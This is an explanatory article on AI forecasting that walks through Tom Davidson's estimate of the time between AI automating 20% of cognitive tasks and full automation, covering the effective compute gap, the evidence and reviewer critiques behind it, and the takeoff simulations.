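# Intervals between partial and full automation in AI forecasting

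## What the interval measures and how it extends a forecast

People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) often want a date for full automation, the point at which AI could do all the cognitive work that people are now paid to do. Some first estimate when AI will reach partial automation, such as being able to do a fifth of that work, and then estimate how much longer full automation would take. That additional calendar time is the interval. Its best-known estimate comes from *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) by Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). His simulations gave a median of about three years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate 100% of them.

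An early date is useful mainly because a forecaster can check it sooner. Someone who in 2026 puts the 20% level in 2029 will learn fairly soon whether the forecast was any good, whereas someone who names only 2045 for full automation may wait two decades. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson similarly argues that correctly predicting the precursors of human-level AI gives a forecaster credibility, and that a wrong prediction is a reason to revise. An early date also needs less extrapolation, since the trends behind it have less time to change.

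The length of the interval also matters beyond its effect on the forecast. If it is short, governments and researchers have little time to react to warning signs. AI progress also has little time to spread around the world, which in Davidson's view raises the chance that one actor pulls far ahead.

### The sum

In its simplest form the method is an addition:

date of full automation = date of early milestone + interval

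The date of the early milestone usually comes from current trends. The interval needs an argument of its own, and Davidson treats it like a journey, with a distance to cover and an average speed:

interval in years = effective compute gap ÷ yearly growth of effective compute

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer uses to train an AI system. Algorithms improve, so the same number of operations produces more capability each year. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the computation used in training by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a base year, which is 2020 in Davidson's case. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software might be equivalent to ten with 2020 software.

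The effective compute gap, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap, is how many times as much effective compute it takes to train AI for full automation as for the early milestone. Forecasters measure it in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so a gap of four orders of magnitude means that training AI for full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to reach the 20% level in 2031. She thinks full automation needs 1,000 times as much effective compute, a gap of three orders of magnitude, and she expects the largest training runs to grow by half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. The interval is 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6 years, so her forecast for full automation is 2037. If the gap were five orders of magnitude, the interval would be 10 years and her forecast would be 2041.

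Effective compute in the largest training run is the product of the money spent on computation, the number of operations each dollar buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms. Because these factors multiply, their growth rates add. As an illustration, Davidson supposes that spending grows at 30% a year and the other two at 40% each. The total is 110%, continuously compounded, so effective compute roughly triples every year, a gain of just under half an order of magnitude. At that pace, a gap of six orders of magnitude takes about 13 years to cross.

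This also explains why forecasts of nearer dates are less uncertain. If effective compute grows by somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, two orders of magnitude take roughly three to five years, and six take ten to fifteen. Splitting the forecast at an early milestone doesn't remove this uncertainty, but it puts most of it in the interval, where a reader can see it. Slower growth in effective compute than expected would both delay the early milestone and lengthen the interval, so a forecaster who moves the 20% date back for that reason should also lengthen the interval.

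The division depends on Davidson's strong assumption that some amount of computation, however large, would have been enough to train AI for full automation with the algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce that amount. Someone who thinks full automation needs an idea that no amount of computation can replace will not accept that the gap has a size. Even if Davidson's assumption holds, the speed is only an average, because AI that does part of the research should make progress faster along the way. Davidson went on to simulate the crossing of the gap for this reason.

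### What counts as a share of the work

The phrase "20% of cognitive tasks" packs in several definitions, and small misreadings of them change what the interval measures.

A cognitive task is any part of work that the human brain does or that a person could do remotely. This covers nearly all office work and much work that looks physical. In Davidson's example, a plumber's cognitive tasks include taking in how a leak looks and sounds, choosing a plan and deciding from second to second what to do next. Only the purely physical labour is excluded.

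Tasks differ in importance, so Davidson weights each one by its economic value in 2020, which he measures by what people earned while doing it:

weight of a task = earnings from time spent on that task ÷ all earnings

If a thousand clerks each spend an hour a day on data entry at $20 an hour, the task accounts for $20,000 a day. If a hundred lawyers each spend an hour a day reading contracts at $200 an hour, that task also accounts for $20,000, so the two have equal weight. Fixing the year keeps these weights constant, much as a price index uses a fixed basket of goods. Otherwise, a task's share of income would fall once AI made it cheap, and the percentage would change for reasons that have little to do with what AI can do.

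Davidson connects the weights with the gap using an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, in which human abilities form a landscape and rising water represents improving AI. If the area of each piece of land is proportional to the value of its tasks, the early milestone is the water level that covers a fifth of the land. The gap is how much further the water must rise to cover the peaks.

AI can readily perform a task if organisations would profit from making the necessary changes to their software and routines, and could finish those changes within a year if they made them a priority. For example, AI can readily book a dental practice's appointments if connecting it to the calendar and phone line would take a few weeks and save money, even if the practice never connects it. AI cannot readily perform the booking if the practice would first have to spend three years rebuilding its patient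 records, even if the AI works well in a demonstration.

To readily automate a task, AI must also have enough computing power to run the copies needed to replace everyone who now does it. If people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion of similar quality. A system that can write only a few thousand performs the task without automating it. Full automation therefore requires slightly more than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that can readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks, even if only one copy can run. In his simulations, this difference usually shifts the interval by less than a year, because computing power for running copies is rarely scarce.

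All of this counts tasks, not jobs. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a popular summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, mistakenly starts the interval at AI that can do 20% of all human jobs. The two measures can differ greatly. AI that could do one fifth of every office worker's day, but not one complete job, would already meet Davidson's milestone.

### Why start at 20%

Davidson chose 20% as the starting point because AI would plainly matter by then but would not yet have remade the economy. He thought 5% was too low, because one or two isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for all of it. By 50%, AI might already be transforming the world, and most of what a forecaster wants warning of would have happened. World output was about $100 trillion a year when he wrote, and about half of it went to workers, so automating a fifth of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion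 a year, assuming firms use AI wherever it is profitable.

Davidson calls the choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary", and his argument gives no reason to prefer it to 15% or 30%. But his three-year interval starts at 20%, so a forecaster who estimates when automation will reach 50% and then adds three years counts the time from 20% to 50% twice.

An early milestone is appealing because people can check it, but Davidson concedes that the percentage of cognitive tasks AI can perform is hard to measure in practice. He adds that the economy has no fixed set of tasks, since new ones keep appearing, and that whether AI can do one task may depend on whether it already does the neighbouring ones. Forecasters therefore often use substitutes such as uplift, the ratio of what a worker or laboratory gets done with AI to what they get done without it. A translator who translates six pages an hour with AI and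 four without has an uplift of 1.5. Uplift is easier to observe than a share of tasks, but it measures something else, so converting one into the other requires a model.

### Takeoff, deployment and AI research

Davidson calls his interval "takeoff speed", but "takeoff" already had another meaning. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how soon superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains, would follow human-level AI. He called that transition "takeoff" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to the summary by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a slow takeoff in Bostrom's sense lasts decades to centuries, a moderate one months to years, and a fast one minutes to days.

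Bostrom's interval starts roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson deliberately chose the earlier interval because he thought there was more disagreement about the time between AI that is below human level but hugely consequential and AI at human level. He separately estimates that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take less than a year. Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND report that they say was mostly drafted with language models, at one point mistakenly describe Davidson's model as estimating the time from human-level AI to substantially superhuman systems. A forecaster who followed that description would add three years after human-level AI instead of before it.

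The interval also leaves out deployment. Both of its ends concern what AI could do, and firms may take much longer to put it to use. In a post that accompanied the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson guessed that it would take about ten years to go from actually using AI in 20% of economic tasks to using it in more than 95%, provided that developers manage to align AI (make it act as intended). He estimated that the corresponding step in capability would take about three years.

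Many forecasters care less about automation of the whole economy than about AI R&D automation, the share of the work of developing AI, such as writing code and running experiments, that AI itself does or could do. Davidson expects AI research to automate earlier than the rest of the economy. There is plenty of code to train on, the work involves little handling of physical things, and researchers know their own tasks better than anyone else's and face fewer regulations and wary customers when they use AI on them. On Davidson's reasoning, however, the interval that starts at 20% automation is longer for AI research than for the whole economy. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's tasks, it may already do much more than 20% of AI research, and that help speeds up the remaining progress. An interval that starts at 20% of AI research starts before most of that help has arrived. A forecaster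 who adds the economy-wide interval to a date for 20% of AI research will therefore get a date that is too early.

Other forecasters define milestones by the kind of worker AI could replace. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project, and a later milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to revise any assumptions that rest on a distant arrival if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research.

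Forecasters must also choose an anchor, the quantity they hold fixed while the interval varies. Some fix today's observed level of automation and count forward through the early milestone. Others fix the compute needed for full automation and place the early milestone some distance below it. The choice of anchor determines whether a longer interval makes the forecast date of full automation later or earlier.

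## Estimating the gap from machine learning and from brains

Davidson's best guess for the effective compute gap is four orders of magnitude, and he thinks anything from one to eight is plausible. Nobody could measure the gap in 2023 because, in his view, no AI had come near the 20% level. He based the estimate instead on indirect comparisons with earlier AI systems and with human and animal brains. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he weights each comparison from 1 to 5 and calls his conclusions from them very tentative.

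### The compute needed for full automation

The gap cannot exceed the distance from the best existing AI to full automation, as long as that AI still falls short of 20%. Davidson's median estimate for full automation is 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms. He started from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra for Open Philanthropy, whose best guess was 10³⁵ operations for AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. He multiplied that by ten because he thinks full automation is harder. The largest training run of the time, which he believed was the one for Google's language model PaLM, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The ceiling is therefore:

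10³⁶ ÷ (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹, or about 11.5 orders of magnitude

In the published summary, Davidson instead gives 7.5 beside the same two inputs. His full report gives "no bigger than 12", which is the correct figure rounded up. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also concluded that 7.5 was an error. Davidson may have copied it from a tighter version of the bound, since 7.5 is the number of orders of magnitude between 3 × 10²⁸, one of his estimates of where the 20% level lies, and 10³⁶.

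He narrowed the estimate by reading papers on how performance grows with compute and by trying GPT-2 and GPT-3 (two generations of OpenAI's language models). He judged that even 300 times the compute of the largest training run at the time would not reach the 20% level. That puts the level above 10²⁷ and the gap below nine orders of magnitude.

The other method extrapolates AI's economic value. Davidson found estimates that this value was doubling about every two years, while the computation used in training runs grew roughly tenfold over the same period. If the AI of 2022 could have added $500 billion a year, it could have automated about 1% of cognitive tasks. Going from 1% to 20% takes 4.3 doublings, and with a tenfold increase in computation per doubling, that implies a training run of about 6 × 10²⁸ operations. On this basis, Davidson puts the 20% level above 3 × 10²⁸ operations, but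 he did not know how reliable the market estimates were, and he notes that future tenfold increases may each add more value than past ones did.

All of these ceilings depend on the estimate that full automation needs 10³⁶ operations, which Alexander describes as having error bars of about ten orders of magnitude. If full automation needed only 10³⁰ operations, a 20% level above 10²⁷ would limit the gap to at most three orders of magnitude, and Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to two or three. If full automation needed 10³⁸ or more, his best guess rises to five or six. A forecaster therefore can't choose the size of the gap and the compute for full automation separately.

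### Progress within one field

GPT-3 took about 100 times as many operations to train as GPT-2, and Davidson assumed that its algorithms were also about three times as efficient. GPT-3 therefore used about 300 times as much effective compute, or 2.5 orders of magnitude more. Davidson considered the improvement large, and guessed that once AI could readily perform 20% of language tasks, it would need two more improvements of that size to perform all of them. The gap would then be a factor of about 90,000 (300 × 300), or about five orders of magnitude.

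In the full report he lowers this to about four. By 2022 researchers had found that a model twice as large should train on twice as much data, which is known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Following it would have made the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 take less compute.

The weak point in Davidson's estimate is his guess of two improvements. With one improvement the gap would be 2.5, and with three it would be 7.5, a span that covers most of his plausible range. Davidson calls the comparison "fraught". People may notice differences between systems near their own level of intelligence more easily than differences between far less intelligent systems.

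The board game Go allows a similar comparison on a numerical scale, the Elo rating. About 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the world's best player. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, gained 300 to 700 points with each doubling of training compute, so crossing the human range would take four to nine doublings, or about one to three orders of magnitude. Davidson reasoned that the range should start roughly where people can earn money from playing. This halves the range to 1,400 points, which would take between 0.5 and 1.5 orders of magnitude more compute to cross.

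A reviewer of the draft, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, thought that none of this was the right kind of evidence and would have dropped most of the comparisons. The gap is the difference in compute between the economically useful tasks that are easiest and hardest for AI. AI had already passed through the whole human range in some fields without entering it in others, so the compute needed to get from average to excellent at Go is weak evidence of how much more the hardest field needs. Davidson accepts that one field understates the gap, so he moves his estimate from this group of comparisons back up to about five.

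### Easy tasks and hard tasks

The reviewer put more trust in comparisons between fields. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated the scores of successive GPT models on a set of language benchmarks. His straight-line extrapolation implied that passing 90% on the last benchmark would need about four orders of magnitude more training compute than passing 90% on the first, and an S-shaped curve implied about five.

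Davidson first left out a text-completion test because it closely resembled the models' training data, which lowered the gap to about four orders of magnitude. He subtracted another order of magnitude for the Chinchilla law, then added two because benchmark designers choose tests that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, while real work varies much more. His best guess was therefore five, with a lower bound of three. Only the original four or five comes from data, and it excludes the benchmark on which models then did worst.

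Some tasks may also need a different kind of training that takes more computation. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that learned the video game StarCraft II largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score), had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ operations to train. GPT-1, a language model of similar size at 117 million parameters, took about 10¹⁹, which is 20,000 times fewer, or just over four orders of magnitude. The reviewer pointed out that this difference could add to the spread among language tasks, so more than eight orders of magnitude might separate the easiest language task from the hardest reinforcement-learning task. The difference matters only if people are paid to do tasks that need reinforcement learning, and the estimate of its size rests on one pair of systems.

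Long-horizon training is one reason AlphaStar cost more, so the two arguments partly overlap. Horizon length, a concept from Bio Anchors, is how much data a model must process, on average, before its developers can tell whether a small change made it better or worse. It may be a second's worth for predicting the next word, but could be months' worth for running a project.

If the model stays the same size, training compute grows in proportion to the horizon. A year has about 30 million seconds, so going from a one-second horizon to a one-year horizon would take 7.5 orders of magnitude more compute. Davidson thought that the 20% level would already need horizons longer than a second and that developers would reach full automation with horizons shorter than a year. Going from ten seconds to a month is a factor of about 260,000, or 5.4 orders of magnitude, and he settled on a gap of more than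 five. He gave this argument a weight of only 2, because he thought the concept's usefulness was debatable and did not know whether AI at the two levels would use very different horizons.

### Brain size

Comparisons with brains give the smallest gaps. After spending a few hours on papers about brain volume and IQ, Davidson concluded that a brain 10% larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. Growing tenfold takes about 24 increases of 10%, so a brain ten times as large would add about 110 points. He supposed that a gain of that size, from an IQ of 45 to 155, would be enough to cross the gap.

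The amount of training compute this represents depends on the analogy. Under the Chinchilla law, a model ten times as large needs ten times as much data and therefore 100 times as much compute, a gap of two orders of magnitude. But people with larger brains don't have more experience. If a larger brain only does more computation on the same experience, the gap is one order of magnitude. Davidson also tried a narrower range, from an IQ of 70 to 125, which halves both figures and gives his lowest estimate, 0.5 orders of magnitude.

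No human brain is ten times as large as another, so he is applying a relationship found among ordinary people far beyond the observed range. He calls this "extrapolating heroically".

The reviewer objected to the Chinchilla version in particular, and knew of no evidence that larger brains within one species learn from more data. There is some evidence across species. The reviewer compared the ages at which young animals reach a certain stage in understanding that hidden objects still exist, and found that the age rises with the number of neurons in the cortex. Cats, with 250 million, take about two weeks, and humans, with 16.3 billion, take about eight months. The reviewer read this as a roughly constant two weeks per billion neurons, but humans have 65 times as many neurons as cats and take only about 17 times as long, so the age rises less than proportionally.

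Davidson also estimates the gap by comparing species. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and he allows another factor of three for better "software". Together these make about a tenfold difference, which implies a gap of one to two orders of magnitude. A comparison with rats implies four to six orders of magnitude, if one accepts that evolution could have bred rats able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. Davidson considers this "not crazy" but finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible.

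The main objection to all of these comparisons is that AI has a different profile of strengths from a brain. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. AI may therefore take over a fifth of cognitive work while still much worse than people at the rest, which would make the gap larger than the brain comparisons suggest. The reviewer added that primates have similar cognitive architectures, so a scaled-up primate would overtake humans at almost everything at once, whereas AI probably would not. On this view, the brain figures are loose lower bounds on the gap.

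Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draw a much stronger conclusion from the same history, that AI might improve abruptly, because chimpanzees and humans have similar brains yet only humans travelled to the moon. A common reply is that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for engineering. Davidson answers on MIRI's behalf with a thought experiment in which evolution selects only for speed. It produces cheetahs and falcons, and then by accident humans, who run slowly but invent cars and rockets.

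Even so, he thinks this evidence is only two or three times as likely if abrupt jumps happen as if they don't, and he leaves his distribution for the gap mostly unchanged. Alexander doubts that a narrow gap is the right description of MIRI's worry, since someone could discover a better kind of AI at any level of compute.

### Jobs that AI can only do in part

Davidson's remaining argument, which has no numerical estimate, concerns the effort of rearranging work around AI's partial abilities. Preparing a presentation involves learning about the topic, planning, writing, checking and speaking. If AI could write the slides only from a plan in a particular format, someone would have to produce that plan, which may take as long as writing the slides. AI that needs so much rearrangement can't "readily" perform the task, so its partial abilities wouldn't count towards the 20%. The early milestone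 would then arrive later and closer to full automation.

He illustrates this with a toy model of 100 small tasks. Each larger task requires 90 of them, and firms can start using AI on a larger task only once it can do 80 of those 90. If AI masters the small tasks in random order, it becomes useful for a typical larger task after mastering about 89 of the 100, and can do the whole task only after mastering nearly all 100. Firms would see almost no automation for most of the period, and nearly all of it would happen at the end.

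The threshold of 80 is an assumption, and real jobs vary. In a footnote, Davidson cites a 2018 finding by Brynjolfsson that most occupations include some tasks suitable for machine learning, but that firms usually have to redesign the job to benefit. Firms would have time to redesign jobs if crossing the gap took decades, but Davidson discounts this because in his simulations AI crosses even a large gap in under 20 years.

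The reviewer questioned whether a smaller gap can substitute for a delay. Both shorten the interval, but they have different effects on what happens during it. For example, explosive growth in AI software requires the time between inventing an improvement and using it to shrink towards zero, and using a smaller gap leaves that assumption hidden and untested.

### From separate figures to four

Davidson's full report gives these estimates and weights:

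| Comparison | Gap in orders of magnitude | Weight (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | At most about 11.5 | 5 |
| Limits of the AI of 2022 | At most about 9 | 3 |
| Easy and hard tasks | Over 3, best guess 5, perhaps 8 | 4 |
| Progress within one field | Over 4, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Long-horizon training | Over 5 | 2 |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3, perhaps 1 | 2 |
| Human brains | Best guess 2 to 3, perhaps 0.5 | 3 |
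| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller | 4 |

A weighted average of the five rows that have a central figure is about 4.2, counting long-horizon training as 5. This is close to the 4 that Davidson chose before allowing for the compute needed for full automation.

The reviewer objected to this kind of averaging because several of the figures are lower bounds, and the largest lower bound is the one that matters. If the gap is at least two based on brains and at least four based on benchmarks, then it is at least four, not three. By this rule, the table puts the gap above five if long-horizon training counts, and above three if a forecaster excludes both that and the comparisons within one field.

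The reviewer concluded that Davidson may have underestimated the gap. The reviewer's logic is right, but the bounds are not strict. They all concern what AI is capable of, while the practical difficulty of partial automation shifts the starting point of the gap and could make the gap smaller than any of these bounds. Davidson kept the comparisons within one field in the published report.

Alexander's restatement for a general audience starts with a ceiling of 12 orders of magnitude and subtracts three for the distance from then-current AI to the 20% level, leaving nine. He then notes that unintelligent and intelligent people differ by less than one order of magnitude in brain size and neuron number, and that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, about two orders of magnitude, seemed smaller than the step from 20% to full automation. His resulting distribution runs from one to nine and is densest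 around four, while Davidson's range ends at eight. Alexander calls these considerations "hand-wavy", which is fair, and Davidson says much the same about them.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put the largest plausible gap in studies of this kind at around 10 orders of magnitude, citing both Cotra and Davidson. Their gap is not the same as Davidson's, because it starts earlier and ends later. It starts when AI first has a noticeable effect on the whole economy, which could happen well before Davidson's starting point of 20%, and ends when the whole economy is automated, including physical work such as general-purpose robotics, which Davidson leaves out. They give this figure in response to the objection that automation might be too slow for explosive growth, and argue that AI developers would cross even a gap of that size fairly quickly.

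### What later models add

Larger training runs since 2023 make Davidson's ceiling easier to test. Suppose, for round numbers, that the largest run of 2026 uses 10²⁷ operations. If algorithms have doubled in efficiency every 2.5 years since 2020, Davidson's cautious assumption, that run is equivalent to about 5 × 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms. If they have doubled every year, it is equivalent to about 6 × 10²⁸. Those figures are 7.2 to 8.3 orders of magnitude below the 10³⁶ ceiling.

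If the resulting AI still falls short of 20%, the upper limit on the gap drops only a little from nine orders of magnitude. If it has reached 20%, a gap of four orders of magnitude is no longer consistent with a requirement of 10³⁶ operations for full automation. Either the gap is at least seven orders of magnitude, or full automation needs only about 10³² operations, a ten-thousandth of Davidson's median.

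*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) provides newer evidence on how evenly AI improves across different kinds of work. It uses thousands of workers' evaluations of how well language models did tasks from the labour market, and counts a rating of 7 or more as a success. It compares older and newer models only on tasks that both attempted. Success rates rose by a similar amount in most job families, although the gains varied even among tasks of similar duration.

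The gap can be large even when AI improves evenly across fields. Suppose AI succeeds at 70% of accounting tasks and 40% of legal tasks, and each new generation of models adds 10 percentage points to both. Accounting reaches 90% after two generations and law after five. If each generation represents one order of magnitude of effective compute, the two fields are three orders of magnitude apart. The spread between fields persists as long as the gains are equal, which supports Finnveden's way of estimating the gap. Calculating the gap from the real ratings would still require an estimate of how much effective compute separates the older models from the newer ones.

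Similar gains across job families also count slightly against the idea that some work lies four orders of magnitude behind the rest because it needs AlphaStar's kind of training. If that were true, the job families that depend on such work should have improved much less. The evidence is weak because a study of language models can only include tasks that a language model can attempt, so it may leave out the hardest work, as benchmarks do. Another problem with the AlphaStar comparison is that developers now commonly apply reinforcement learning to models that have already learned from large amounts of text, so other work may not require as much extra compute as a game-playing system did.

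The reviewer had also worried that effective compute might miss some kinds of progress. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, looked to the reviewer like a qualitative advance rather than a more efficient use of the same compute. The reviewer would not have been shocked if a similar trick had led to full automation within a few years. Developers have since trained models to reason in this way.

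Better algorithms may also help more at larger scale. The reviewer cited a 2021 comparison by Droppo and Elibol of transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older design. The advantage of transformers grew with compute. If that trend held over the 12 orders of magnitude from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶, the advantage would grow by a factor of about 150, and three such advances would together give a factor of several million. The gap, measured in 2020 operations, could then be as large as Davidson thinks or larger, and a few new designs could still cover most of it.

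## Simulations that turn the gap into years

To turn a gap of about four orders of magnitude into years, a forecaster must estimate how fast effective compute will grow while AI crosses it. Davidson estimates this with an economic simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, wrote the code and ran the simulations. Its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where visitors can run the model with their own assumptions.

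### How the simulation works

The simulation tracks the three factors that multiply to give the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent on operations

At each time step, the simulation multiplies these three factors to get effective compute, then looks up what share of cognitive tasks AI trained with that much can perform. It also checks whether the world has enough chips to run the AI copies needed. It then calculates how much AI adds to research and to the economy, updates the factors and starts again.

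*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical outline, divides economic activity into producing goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each has a formula that combines capital (such as machines), human labour and the effective compute that runs AI. Better AI raises the output of all three. Higher output of goods and services pays for a larger training run, and faster research lets each dollar spent on it buy more effective compute, so the next AI is better.

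Davidson's best guess is that 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms are enough to automate 20% of tasks, and 10³⁶ are enough to automate all of them. The model's code spaces the other levels in fixed proportion to the distance between these two. With these settings, AI can automate 6% of tasks at about 5 × 10³⁰ operations and 50% at about 5 × 10³³.

### How spending becomes progress

Davidson bases hardware and software progress on semi-endogenous growth models, a standard tool for studying innovation. In these models, progress depends on the total spent on research so far. Each improvement is harder to find than the last, so constant research effort produces slower and slower progress. Davidson's fit to past data suggests that each doubling of total spending on hardware research gives about five doublings of operations per dollar. For software, the figure is about 1.25 doublings, though he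 considers the spending data behind it shaky.

Investment jumps when AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, a moment Davidson calls "wake up". Growth in the labour and capital used for hardware research then rises from about 4% a year to about 17%, and growth in software research labour rises from about 20% to 25%. World spending on AI chips doubles every three years or so, and the largest training run takes up a rapidly growing share of those chips. Davidson based these rates on past growth in chip sales, in American defence and space research after the Second World War, and in wartime munitions production.

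The jump in hardware research takes years to have much effect. Suppose annual spending is 1 unit and past spending totals 20 units, so the total is growing 5% a year. If annual spending then grows 17% a year, it reaches about 3.9 units after eight years, but the total is 37 units and growing only 10.5% a year. Davidson therefore expects operations per dollar to keep doubling only about every three years at first.

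After wake-up, software grows at about 31% a year, operations per dollar at about 23% and world spending on chips at about 22%. Together these give a speed of roughly a third of an order of magnitude a year. Davidson uses a slightly higher 0.4, and hardware progress does speed up over time. He puts the total at 0.7 while the largest training run is also taking a growing share of the world's chips. He writes that this share triples each year, but the 72% growth rate he gives beside that corresponds to a doubling, and so does the 0.7 total.

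This share can't grow for long, because one training run cannot use more chips than exist. If it contributes one order of magnitude in total, a gap of four leaves three for the other sources of growth:

(4 − 1) ÷ 0.4 = 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to 8

By the same calculation, a gap of two orders of magnitude takes 2.5 years to cross. Halving the gap cuts the interval by two thirds, because developers can cross much of a small gap just by buying a larger share of the existing chips.

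### What partial automation adds

The toy calculation leaves out the effect of AI on its own development. To include that effect, Davidson adapts a formula that economists use to model automation.

Suppose AI takes over a share x of all tasks. The people who did those tasks move to the remaining ones, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much labour. If AI raises its own tasks to the same level, total output rises by that factor:

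smallest gain = 1/(1 − x)

AI can soon do far more than that, because developers can run many copies. But extra work on the automated tasks helps less and less while people remain the limit on the others. In the formula, a number written ρ (rho) describes how well more of one task makes up for less of another. If the amount of AI work grows without limit, the gain approaches:

largest gain = 1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

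Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3.

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.95 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

If a research group divides its time equally between writing code and deciding which experiments to run, having AI write the code lets people spend twice as long on deciding. The group then gets twice as much done, as long as AI writes code fast enough to keep up. With unlimited code, people could test many versions of every idea, but they would still have to choose the ideas, so the group would get at most eight times as much done.

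The maximum gain depends heavily on ρ, and Davidson describes the evidence for ρ's value as only weakly relevant. If ρ were −1.25, the exponent would be 1.8, and automating half the tasks would multiply output by at most 3.5 instead of 8.

The same multipliers apply to research. If rising investment doubles the human contribution and AI doubles the resulting total, four times as much research gets done. Davidson adds that these are immediate gains. Part of the gain fades because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner.

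The full model also limits the gains by assuming that a fixed share of tasks needs machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do all cognitive work, with no extra equipment, would raise world output about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives a figure of about fourfold for world output. In software research, the computing power needed for experiments plays the role of equipment.

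Another assumption makes full automation easier to reach. AI often does better when given longer to think, so developers can make up for less computation in training by using more when they run the model. Davidson cites an OpenAI finding that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. He estimates that by the time anyone can afford a training run of 10³⁶ operations, the world could run about ten trillion copies of the trained model. Developers could use some of that capacity to get the same output from a less capable model, which he thinks could cut the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer of his draft calculated a limit of about three orders of magnitude and urged him to switch on this feature, which the draft had left off.

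### From eight years to three

The full model first adds complications that lengthen the toy estimate, including delays in building chip factories, a distinction between the chips made each year and all those in use, and partial duplication of work among researchers. With these changes, but still without AI doing any research, crossing the gap takes about 12 years.

Adding AI automation cuts the 12 years to about five, roughly 2.5 times as fast. A simplified calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose the automated share, x, rises evenly from 20% to 100% as AI crosses the gap, and progress speeds up only by the smallest gain, 1/(1 − x). Each point in the gap then takes (1 − x) of the time it would take without AI automation. This fraction falls evenly from 0.8 to zero, so it averages 0.4, and 0.4 × 12 years is 4.8 years. The close match is partly luck, since the simulation includes both larger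 gains and diminishing returns, but the calculation shows that most of the time is spent early in the gap, while AI still helps little.

These figures use Davidson's best guess for every input. To allow for uncertainty, he ran 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations, drawing the inputs at random. He gave each input a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value. Half the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and half between the best guess and the aggressive value.

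Davidson also made some inputs vary together. If spending on software research grows quickly in a simulation, spending on hardware research usually does too, and a high compute requirement for full automation usually comes with a larger gap. He suspects he made these links too strong, which would exaggerate the extreme results. On the other hand, no input can fall outside the range he chose for it.

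Some random combinations imply that AI at the time could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. Davidson rejected these and redrew every value except the compute requirement for full automation. This lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median interval from about five years to about four. Four years is about what one would expect from the smaller gap alone, since 5 × 3.3 ÷ 4 is 4.1.

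The last step, from four years to three, comes from allowing AI research to be easier to automate than other work. When AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, it might already do 40% of research tasks. Under the formulas above, that multiplies research by 1.7 to 4.6, compared with 1.25 to 1.95 if it could do only 20% of research tasks.

*What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on the same framework, estimates an interval of about three years without running a simulation. Over the previous decade, effective compute in the largest training runs grew by about one order of magnitude a year, half of it from higher spending. The slides assume that spending growth slows during the interval, while AI helps to double the rate of improvement in both algorithms and hardware. Effective compute then grows by 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, so a gap of 3.5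 orders of magnitude takes 2.7 years to cross. The slides also give half a year for a gap of one order of magnitude at a rate of 2 a year, and 16 years for a gap of eight at a rate of 0.5.

The slides assume the speed-up from AI instead of deriving it, so they are not independent confirmation. They also assume much faster software progress than the main model. The slides' figure for the last decade is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling about every nine months, whereas Davidson's model uses a cautious doubling time of 2.5 years before wake-up.

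### The range of results

The table gives the simulated intervals from 20% to 100% automation and Davidson's own estimates, which adjust for what the model leaves out. The 10th percentile, for example, is the interval that one simulation in ten matched or fell below.

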